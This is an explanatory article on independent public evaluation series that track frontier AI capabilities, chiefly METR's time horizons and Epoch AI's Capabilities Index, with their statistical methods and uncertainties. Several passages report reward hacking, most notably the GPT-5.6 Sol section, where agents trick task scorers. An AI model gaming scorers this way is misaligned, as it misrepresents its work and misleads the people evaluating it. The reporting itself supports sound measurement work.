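# Independent public evaluation series for tracking frontier AI capabilities over time

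## What a public evaluation series is and what a trend claim asserts

In an evaluation series, one operator tests successive AI models by a documented method and publishes the results, so that readers can compare models from different years. Developers of large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, release new versions every few months and usually present each as an advance on the last. Epoch AI (2024), a research organisation that studies how AI is developing, noted when it launched its own series that the field often relied on developers' claims about their models. According to Brundage (2026), AI systems get less rigorous third-party scrutiny than company accounts or food supply chains do.

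Most readers take away a trend from a series, shown as a line on a chart that plots some measure of ability against release date. The best-known chart of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest instalment in November 2026 and states the trend claim in its title. Whether a chart supports such a claim depends on how the tester obtained each point.

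### Basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, one of the two benchmarks Epoch AI began with, consists of doctorate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the set of tasks an "evaluation" and notes that others call it a benchmark. That paper is from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which joins nine countries and the European Union.

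A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-5 was a frontier model in August 2025 but not by late 2026. Someone has to decide which releases qualify, often before any tests have been run. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the amount of computing used to train a system as one rough guide, but notes that it could miss systems that pose risks.

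Elicitation is everything a tester does at test time to bring out what a model can do. For example, a model asked to find the fault in a computer program may fail with a one-line request and a single try, but may succeed with a clearer request, a way to run the program and five tries. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a model got on a test and the score it could reach with better elicitation. Nobody observes that higher score directly, so the size of the gap is always an estimate.

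A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and runs it in a loop, so it can work through a task in many steps. For the faulty program, the scaffold would pass the model's commands to a computer, return the output and ask for the next command. A model and its scaffold together form an agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the standing web page of the series, lists several scaffolds that METR's staff choose from, including Claude Code and Codex, which programmers also use in their ordinary work.

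The token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write during one attempt, measured in tokens, which are short pieces of text that are often parts of words. A model that needs two million tokens to find the fault will fail under a budget of one million, however able it is.

### What sets a series apart from other tests

A paper that introduces a benchmark usually reports scores only for the models available at the time. METR's series began with such a paper. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert working time, at which a model has a stated chance of success, usually 50%. The paper grew into a series because METR kept applying the method. The log on METR's page lists new models in most months between March 2025 and May 2026, along with corrections.

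A leaderboard shows how models currently rank against one another. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from different models and vote for the better one. Costa (2026) points out in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* that these votes measure how useful people find a model relative to others, and that the mix of prompts keeps changing. A model can also lose its rank without getting worse, because stronger models arrive. A leaderboard can also serve as an evaluation series if its operator documents the settings behind each score and keeps old scores comparable with new ones.

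Developers also let outside testers assess models before release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which describes the practice of the industry body's member developers, presents third-party assessment chiefly as a way to confirm evaluations or claims about safety. Such a test informs a decision about one model, and its results may stay private. A model tested this way can also enter a public series. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release that month, and the model was then added to the public chart. METR's policy is to publish an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the figure.

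### What "independent" and "public" can mean

An operator can be independent in some ways but not others. The plainest form of independence is separate ownership, where the tester does not belong to the company whose model it tests. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, on the usual alternative, in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

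An evaluator that AI developers don't own may still get some of its resources from the companies it tests. METR, for example, states on its home page that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens for its work. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund instead.

Independence also depends on who chooses the tests. The UK institute lists the freedom to choose which risks to examine as one source of outside testers' legitimacy. A contractor that runs a developer's list of tests to the developer's instructions is separately owned but has little other independence.

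Control of publication can vary independently of all of these. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. That study drew on information from inside the company, whereas outside auditors typically have access only to the public interfaces that customers use, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*.

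"Public" can also mean different things. An operator may publish only scores, which readers can quote but not check. If it also describes its method, readers can judge whether the test was sensible, and with the analysis code and raw data they can recompute the result. Transcripts, the full records of what a model read and wrote, can reveal reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task.

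Outsiders can repeat the whole test only if they have the test items, but questions published on the web can end up in the training data of later models. This is called contamination, and it can make a model score higher than it would on unseen questions. Operators therefore often keep a held-out set of questions hidden from the public and from developers. METR releases analysis code and raw data but keeps some tasks private.

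The risk of misuse is a second reason for secrecy when tests involve weapons or hacking. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to state what a test is for and which kind of user it represents. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, evaluators may still withhold dangerous datasets to prevent misuse and contamination.

### The main series in late 2026

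The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs two of the main series. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) publishes evaluations of individual models, and Costa describes its May 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro as a combination of several kinds of measurement. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported that NIST's newer programme, AITE, uses blind test data, which models cannot have been exposed to in advance.

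| Operator and series | What it measures | Start | What the operator publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, time horizons | Length of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that agents complete, in human expert time | March 2025 | Scores, method, analysis code and raw data; some tasks stay private |
| Epoch AI, AI Benchmarking Hub | Scores on difficult benchmarks, from its own test runs | November 2024 | Scores, with downloadable data and details of each result |
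| UK AI Security Institute, Frontier AI Trends Report and test reports | Capabilities that could cause serious harm, and the strength of safeguards | Testing since November 2023 | Trends report, selected results and its test software, Inspect |
| CAISI, evaluations of individual models | Overall capability on a common scale, and the cost of reaching it | By May 2026 | Reports on single models; some tasks held out |
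| NIST, AITE | Performance on blind data, at first for models that handle images and text | 2026 | Programme description; test data hidden in advance |

### Where a score comes from

It is tempting to read a score as a property of the model, like its price. Costa treats it as an observation that arises when a particular model meets a particular test under particular conditions, and writes this as an identity:

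Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Here Y is the score, and θ (theta) is the model's underlying ability on the test date. Nobody observes this ability directly, and it may have several dimensions. The protocol p covers prompts and scaffold, and r is the resource budget, such as tokens and reasoning effort. Together, p and r make up elicitation. The scoring procedure j may be an answer key, a human marker or another AI model. The function h represents one version of the benchmark and converts ability into a score under the stated conditions, and ε (epsilon) is random error. Costa does not fit the equation to data but uses it to make explicit the assumptions behind a trend.

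A change in any one term can change Y. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks, which changes h, and METR switched test software at the same time. According to NAAIMES, more reasoning effort generally raises scores, though the amount varies by subject. Costa cites work in which the same answers received different scores when the AI judge changed, which is a change in j.

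NAAIMES warns that even the same model may have materially different capabilities when served by different providers, for example because one of them has compressed it to save computing. Setting a model to its least random mode does not eliminate ε, because outputs still vary from run to run. METR runs every task six times for each model. NIST has tried more elaborate statistical models of this uncertainty on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks.

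### When a rising line is evidence of rising ability

Let an older model score Y₁ on test version h₁, and a newer model Y₂ on version h₂. Write s₁ and s₂ for the protocol, resources and scoring that went with each. The identity then splits the gain into three parts:

Y₂ − Y₁ = [h₂(θ₂; s₂) − h₂(θ₁; s₂)] + [h₂(θ₁; s₂) − h₁(θ₁; s₁)] + (ε₂ − ε₁)

The first bracket compares the two models under the new method, which is what people mean by progress. The second bracket contains only the older model and measures how much its score shifts because the method changed.

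For example, an older model might score 40% with one attempt per question and a newer one 60% with five, so the chart shows a gain of 20 points. If the older model scores 52% when the tester gives it five attempts too, then, random error aside, 12 of the 20 points came from the extra attempts and 8 from the newer model. Testing the same models under both the old and the new method is called a bridge run. METR did this with version 1.1, re-estimating the time horizons of 14 models.

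A series that never changed its method would have no second bracket, but few can keep their method fixed for long because models improve until they score so high that a test no longer separates them, a state known as saturation. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged version 1.1 as nearly saturated. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

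A bridge run also has limits, because a change of method may affect some models more than others. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how correcting a mistake in METR's statistical analysis lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. The correction changed the slope of the trend line even though the models were the same. A bridge run using only old models would have understated the effect on the new ones.

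It is also not always right to hold p and r fixed. NAAIMES calls for the same scoring every time but lets the prompts and settings depend on the purpose of the test, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do. An operator may therefore tune the settings for each model, with equal care. The resulting trend line is legitimate, but it shows what testers could get out of the models available at each date, and some of the rise comes from better scaffolds. Readers can allow for this only if the operator records what it tried. The operator should also tune on different items from those used for the final score, or the score will overstate the model's ability.

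The choice of models also affects the trend line. METR says its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026, it still lacked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, among others.

If all of this is in order, a rising line supports the claim that later models are better at what the test measures. Saying that models are "twice as good" or that progress is "speeding up" is a stronger claim, because it concerns the size of the steps. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that such claims need a scale on which one unit always means the same amount, as a degree Celsius does, and that no measure of AI capability has this property. Benchmark scores can mostly put models in order. The time horizon has natural units, hours and minutes, but does not fully escape the objection. Fithian (2026) calculates in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the step from 3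 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

Rate and level are also separate claims. The doubling time is how long the measured quantity takes to double along the fitted trend. If every human completion time behind METR's chart were too long by the same factor, all the time horizons would be wrong, but the doubling time would be unaffected. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling times held up better than the horizons.

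A trend in one ability does not establish a trend in others. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects time horizons to vary greatly between fields. Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, needs to be measured separately, because a model could answer more questions correctly than its predecessor and still be more overconfident about those it gets wrong.

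## Tasks timed against human experts

METR based the time horizon on task length because agents often seem to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills or knowledge that single steps require. In its March 2025 announcement of the method, METR also reported that the time an expert takes on a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed.

A two-hour time horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long an agent can work alone. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in part because they can often write code in one go where a person would build it up in stages.

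### The tasks and their human times

Version 1.1 of the task suite, which METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. According to Alexander Barry's March 2026 METR note on modelling assumptions, 66 are very short software tasks from a set called SWAA, 157 come from a broader collection called HCAST, and 5 come from RE-Bench, where the agent has to optimise something, such as a machine learning program. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and the longest take between 20 and 30 hours. Each task has an automatic scorer that returns a pass or a fail.

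A task has to be one coherent piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Finding a fault in a complex system is different, because each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

METR measures how long a task takes by timing paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR usually gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. It then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. The participants are new to the task, whereas most professionals already know the project they are working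 on. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, and thinks its task lengths are probably too long for an expert who has the context.

Many tasks have no such measurement, because nobody attempted them or too few people succeeded. Fithian and Drew Nguyen, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, put the share at 29% of the suite. For these tasks, METR uses an expert's estimate. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

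### From attempts to a time horizon

An agent attempts each task six times according to METR's standing page, though Barry's note gives eight as typical. Reviewers then look for reward hacking and rescore runs where necessary. This leaves a success rate for every task, and METR fits a curve through these rates for each model:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the human time for the task. The fit chooses the other two numbers. The first, h, is the 50% time horizon, because at t = h the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half. The slope β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The same equation is easier to use in terms of odds:

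p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

If β is 1, a task half as long as the time horizon has 2 to 1 odds of success, or a 67% chance. If β is 0.6, the same task has a chance of about 60%.

To choose h and β, METR maximises a weighted log-likelihood, which is higher the better the curve predicts the results:

Σ w [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

The sum runs over all the tasks, and S is the share of attempts that succeeded. The weight w is 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in the task's family. Families have between 1 and 20 tasks, and without weights the large ones would dominate the result. With these weights, a family of 16 tasks counts for as much as 4 unrelated tasks.

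METR calculates its confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. Each round draws task families at random from the suite, then tasks from those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve to the resulting dataset. The spread of h over many rounds gives the interval. The interval reflects how much h would vary with another set of tasks of the same kind. It doesn't account for errors in the human times, which every round treats as exact, or for the choice of curve.

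Half of all attempts failing is a low standard for most work, so METR also reports an 80% time horizon. It comes from the same curve. At p = 0.8 the odds are 4, which gives (h/t)^β = 4, and solving for t gives

t = h(1/4)^(1/β)

For a model with h = 12 hours, the 80% time horizon is 3 hours if β = 1, but only about 1 hour 11 minutes if β = 0.6. The second case is close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, which has a 50% time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% time horizon of roughly 1 hour 10 minutes. At 99% the formula gives about 7 minutes for β = 1 and about 20 seconds for β = 0.6. METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and the result would depend heavily on choices of method and on a few broken tasks.

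A model's 50% success rate on two-hour tasks reflects both differences between tasks and variation between attempts at the same task. METR found that GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts at a task therefore add less information than the same number of independent attempts would. Fithian and Nguyen calculate that if attempts were independent, all runs of a model on a task would agree in about 60% of cases, but they actually agree in 83%.

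### Versions and corrections

The March 2025 version had 170 tasks and covered models back to GPT-2, from 2019. The 50% time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months. METR reported that an exponential trend fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. The method does not guarantee an exponential trend, because METR estimates each time horizon without using the model's release date.

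For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or a scorer was easy to exploit. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the uncertainty intervals around the highest estimates. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

METR ran five models on the old tasks in both its own test software, Vivaria, and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect to see how much switching to Inspect affected the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect, while GPT-4o scored 9.2 and 6.0. Two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher in Vivaria. METR attributes most of the change between versions to the new tasks and random variation between runs.

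The new tasks also made the trend steeper, even though the models had not changed. Estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131. Over the whole period, it stayed at 196 days when METR used the previous version's estimates for the oldest models. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the pool without rigid selection criteria.

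In early March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its software had been subtracting a penalty proportional to β², a common technique called regularisation that pulls a parameter towards zero, and this made every curve slightly too flat. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's time horizon, so a flatter curve through those results reaches 50% success at a longer task length, and the estimate of h is too high. For a weak model, the estimate is too low.

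By this time the suite was running out of hard tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) described how quickly this happened. In January, shortly before joining METR, Cotra had predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a time horizon of about 24 hours. Opus 4.6 came out soon afterwards and was estimated at about 12 hours, more than double the figure for Opus 4.5, which was two and a half months older. But the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra did not take the estimate literally. When a model solves most of the tasks in a suite, few results are left to determine where its success rate falls to one half. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it noted on the page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

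### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored reward hacking.

There is a case for more than one way of scoring runs in which an agent tricks the scorer. Counting such a run as a failure reflects that the agent did not do the task, but it understates the agent's ability if the agent could have done the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. The choice would matter less for a model in the middle of the range, which would have plenty of honest passes and failures on either side of its time horizon. For a model near the top of the suite, a handful of long tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%.

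The two ends of the range differ by a factor of about 25, or 4.6 doublings. At the rate given in METR's next update, one doubling every 3.6 months, that is nearly a year and a half of progress. The upper figure is also at least nine times as long as any task in version 1.1, so it reflects the formula's behavior outside the data more than the model's ability.

### The November 2026 update

Faisal (2026), drawing on reporting by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the exponential trend continued with the much longer TH2 tasks METR added in November 2026. The length of tasks that frontier models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, and recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

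METR also tested models on tasks that automatic scorers cannot mark. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reported that the staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models improved somewhat on the design task. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can clear the bar without being useful. Faisal gives a less favourable account, in which no model clears the bar on work that needs judgment.

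These results matter for the trend because reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model practises and gets rewards for success, works best where a computer can check the answer. Every task in METR's original suite can be checked this way, so the suite samples the kind of work on which training has been most effective. OpenAI has found that its models do less well on real tasks from its employees than on the easier tasks in that suite.

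Nobody can yet draw a comparable trend line for tasks that require judgment, because a verdict of "borderline" has no unit and so can't double. The full title of Kinniment and colleagues' update ends with "and are getting harder to measure", and Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects that trends on such tasks will remain difficult to establish.

### How much depends on the analysis

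In the March 2026 note, Barry refitted METR's data under a range of other assumptions, focusing mainly on Opus 4.6, then the model closest to the upper limit of the task suite.

| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Cap all task lengths at 8 hours | about 10 to 11 h |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
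| Correct for noise in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Use private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Use private tasks only and correct for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The row on short tasks is the strangest, because fewer failures lower the 50% time horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, but models occasionally fail them. Confident wrong predictions sharply reduce the likelihood, so the fit flattens the whole curve to make those failures less improbable, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% time horizon by a quarter and nearly doubles the 80% time horizon, to over two hours.

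Barry tried several curves that avoid this problem. One caps the chance of success at 99.5%, which allows for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Others approach certainty more slowly, or follow the observed success rates directly instead of using a formula. For recent models, these alternatives reduced the 50% time horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% time horizon by up to 100%. Barry also compared how well each method predicted results on task families not used to fit it. The best was a logistic curve with a single slope, β, for all models, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model mostly adds noise.

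About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a model on them, accidentally or deliberately. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% time horizons by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, almost entirely because of RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one RE-Bench task that its predecessor had always failed, and its success rate on three others was between 86% and 100%, up from between 25% and 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also good at optimisation problems in general. Barry's explanation is that a few tasks can change the result a lot. This seems right, but it is also a reason to be cautious about the result.

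The human times are noisier than they look on the chart. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. In noisy data the most extreme values tend to be exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR lists, which would make the strongest models look better than they are.

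To estimate the size of this effect, Barry used a technique called SIMEX, which adds increasing amounts of artificial noise to the task lengths, records how the time horizon changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise. This reduced the estimated time horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%. That figure relies on extrapolating beyond the data, and the added noise had erratic effects. Doubling the noise sometimes left the time horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. For models before Opus 4.5, the noise made little difference to the 50% time horizon.

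Every value in the table lies within METR's published interval for Opus 4.6, though the last is barely above the lower bound of 5.3 hours. Barry still considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any analysis choice. The uncertainty from task selection is often a factor of two in each direction.

### Whether human time measures difficulty

The logistic curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian and Nguyen tested this assumption in October 2026 on the results of 26 models. They replaced the straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, shared by all models and fitted to the data. Their fuller version also gives each task its own difficulty, which depends partly on its human time and partly on its family.

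The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes 3 minutes, so a slight improvement in a model can raise its time horizon a great deal in this range. Fithian and Nguyen's estimates predicted unseen results better than the standard method on all 12 measures they used. The two methods' estimates differed most for six models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the methods nearly agreed.

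Fithian and Nguyen's analysis also gives each model an ability score based on all the tasks, without converting it to minutes. When put on the same scale, these scores match METR's published time horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the analysis's corrected time horizons do. METR's chart may therefore show ability on this suite well even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

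On 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis of the human times. METR's method treats each time as exact, even if it comes from only one or two attempts, and ignores people who tried and failed. Accounting for the uncertainty in these times widened the intervals for time horizons by 14%. Including failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, because people who gave up on a task would presumably have needed longer than those who finished it. If all the human times were off in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the time horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

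ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data. If it did, the times for hard tasks are too short compared with those for easy ones, because an average expert would need longer. Correcting for this would lengthen the times for hard tasks more than those for easy ones, and progress would look faster than it does now.

### Level, ranking and slope

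The level of a time horizon is the least reliable of the three. Barry's correction for noise lowers the figure for Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40 percent, while ErnestScribbler's allowance for failed human attempts raises time horizons by about as much, so readers can't correct the chart with a single factor. A published value of five hours is good evidence that the model's time horizon is hours rather than minutes or weeks. Above 16 hours, the version 1.1 suite can't support even that much precision.

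The models' rankings are more certain than their overlapping intervals suggest. In version 1.1, the interval is 74 to 201 minutes for o3 and 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5. Most of that width comes from the random choice of tasks, and both models attempted the same tasks, so a sample with many difficult ones lowers both estimates but has little effect on their order. Opus 4.6 also stayed ahead of Opus 4.5 when Barry removed the public tasks, although its time horizon fell by 40%.

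The order of models can still depend on the success rate. Suppose one model has h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, and another has h = 9 hours and β = 1. The first leads at 50%, but the second leads at 80%, with a horizon of 2 hours 15 minutes against 1 hour 11 minutes. Such reversals cannot occur with the shared β that did best in Barry's comparison, so some of those in the published figures may be noise. Reward hacking is a more serious problem for rankings. GPT-5.6 Sol would rank just below Opus 4.6, a model several months older, with a horizon of 11 hours, but far above it with a horizon of 270 hours.

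The slope is the most reliable part of the series because the time horizons cover such a wide range. From the first GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, to Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, the time horizon doubled about 7.7 times. Barry's correction for noise suggests that the true time horizon of Opus 4.6 is 36% lower, an error that would badly mislead someone who wanted to know what the model can do. But the correction would only reduce the number of doublings to about 7.0, making the doubling time 9% longer.

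Acceleration is harder to establish. In the original version, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 129 to 211 days, which overlapped the interval for the whole period, 162 to 223 days. In version 1.1, the interval since 2023 was 107 to 161 days, just below the figures for the whole period, so the case for a recent speed-up became much stronger when the tasks changed. The November figure of 3.6 months, about 110 days, does not strengthen that case further, because METR had already found 109 days for models since 2024 with the original tasks and 89 days with version 1.1.

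All of these checks on the slope used tasks of up to 30 hours. The extension to a working week depends on new, much longer tasks, and on human time remaining as good a guide to difficulty for them as it was for shorter tasks. Fithian and Nguyen see no reason to assume this in advance. If difficulty levels off again somewhere beyond 30 hours, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, time horizons will rise sharply there without a matching gain in ability. If difficulty rises more steeply, the line will flatten while models keep improving at the same rate.

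## Indices that put many benchmarks on one scale

METR keeps its series going by adding longer tasks, but a series that relies on existing benchmarks is limited by the short stretch of AI progress each one covers. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported 88% for Claude Fable 5, which came out that June. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced a still later model, gives a score of 98%, leaving almost no room to measure further improvement. Epoch AI estimates that a benchmark usually lasts one to three years.

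Scores are as uninformative at the bottom of a benchmark's range as at the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much more capable. At the top, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both come close to full marks on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense.

The paper's remedy uses models that have been tested on more than one benchmark. If several models do well on an old benchmark and badly on a new one, the new one is harder, and the size of the drop shows by how much. Analysts can then compare a model tested only on the new benchmark with one tested only on the old. Epoch AI publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI owns the index, though Google DeepMind funded the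 paper.

### The model behind ECI

ECI adapts item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. CAISI uses a related method in its own evaluations. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the predicted score of a model on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function from METR's formula. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. METR's formula has the same form, with log h in place of C and log t in place of D. But METR bases difficulty on how long tasks take humans, whereas Epoch AI infers it only from AI models' scores.

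Each benchmark has a slope α, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A model's ECI has to rise by about 35 points for its WeirdML score to go from 20% to 80%, but by only about 13 points for the same gain on ARC-AGI. A steeper benchmark separates models of similar ability better but saturates sooner.

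An invented example shows how the linking works. Two tests each have a slope of 1, and the easy one is assigned a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. Since σ(1) is 0.73 and σ(−1) is 0.27, A's capability is one unit above the easy test's difficulty and one unit below the hard test's. A's capability is therefore 1, and the hard test's difficulty is 2. A year later, model B takes only the hard test and scores 50%, so its capability is 2. The formula predicts that B would score σ(2), or 88%, on the easy test.

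B's position depends on A's results as well as its own. Suppose the tester had run A on the hard test with a better scaffold and A had scored 35%. The estimated difficulty of the hard test would drop to about 1.6, and B's estimated capability would drop with it, although B still scored 50%. With only one model linking the tests, nobody could detect this. ECI has many such links, so these errors partly cancel out.

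### Fitting the scale

Ho and colleagues chose the values of C, D and α that minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each quantity and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. A model's published ECI is the mean of its range, with a 90% interval. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of its position.

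Epoch AI gives the software only benchmark scores. It leaves out when a model was released, who made it and how much computing went into it, so nothing in the method forces estimated capability to rise over time.

The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit size. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150, which makes one ECI point a twentieth of the distance between them. Because those two scores are fixed, they have no uncertainty intervals, and any other model's interval describes its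 position relative to them.

### How fast the index has risen

Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026 include these models, each of which set a record or held one of the two fixed positions:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
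| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

To find out whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, kept the 17 that had set a record, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. The best-fitting break was 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date (90% interval 6 to 11) and by 15.5 points a year after it (13 to 18), a 1.85-fold speed-up (interval 1.3 to 3.1). In resampled data, the two lines beat a single line 80% to 90% of the time, depending on the criterion. Epoch AI did not test them against smooth exponential growth.

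Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curve shapes by how well they predicted later data. Separate lines for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and other models gave the best predictions on three measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of maths benchmarks. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain. A fourth measure, built from WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

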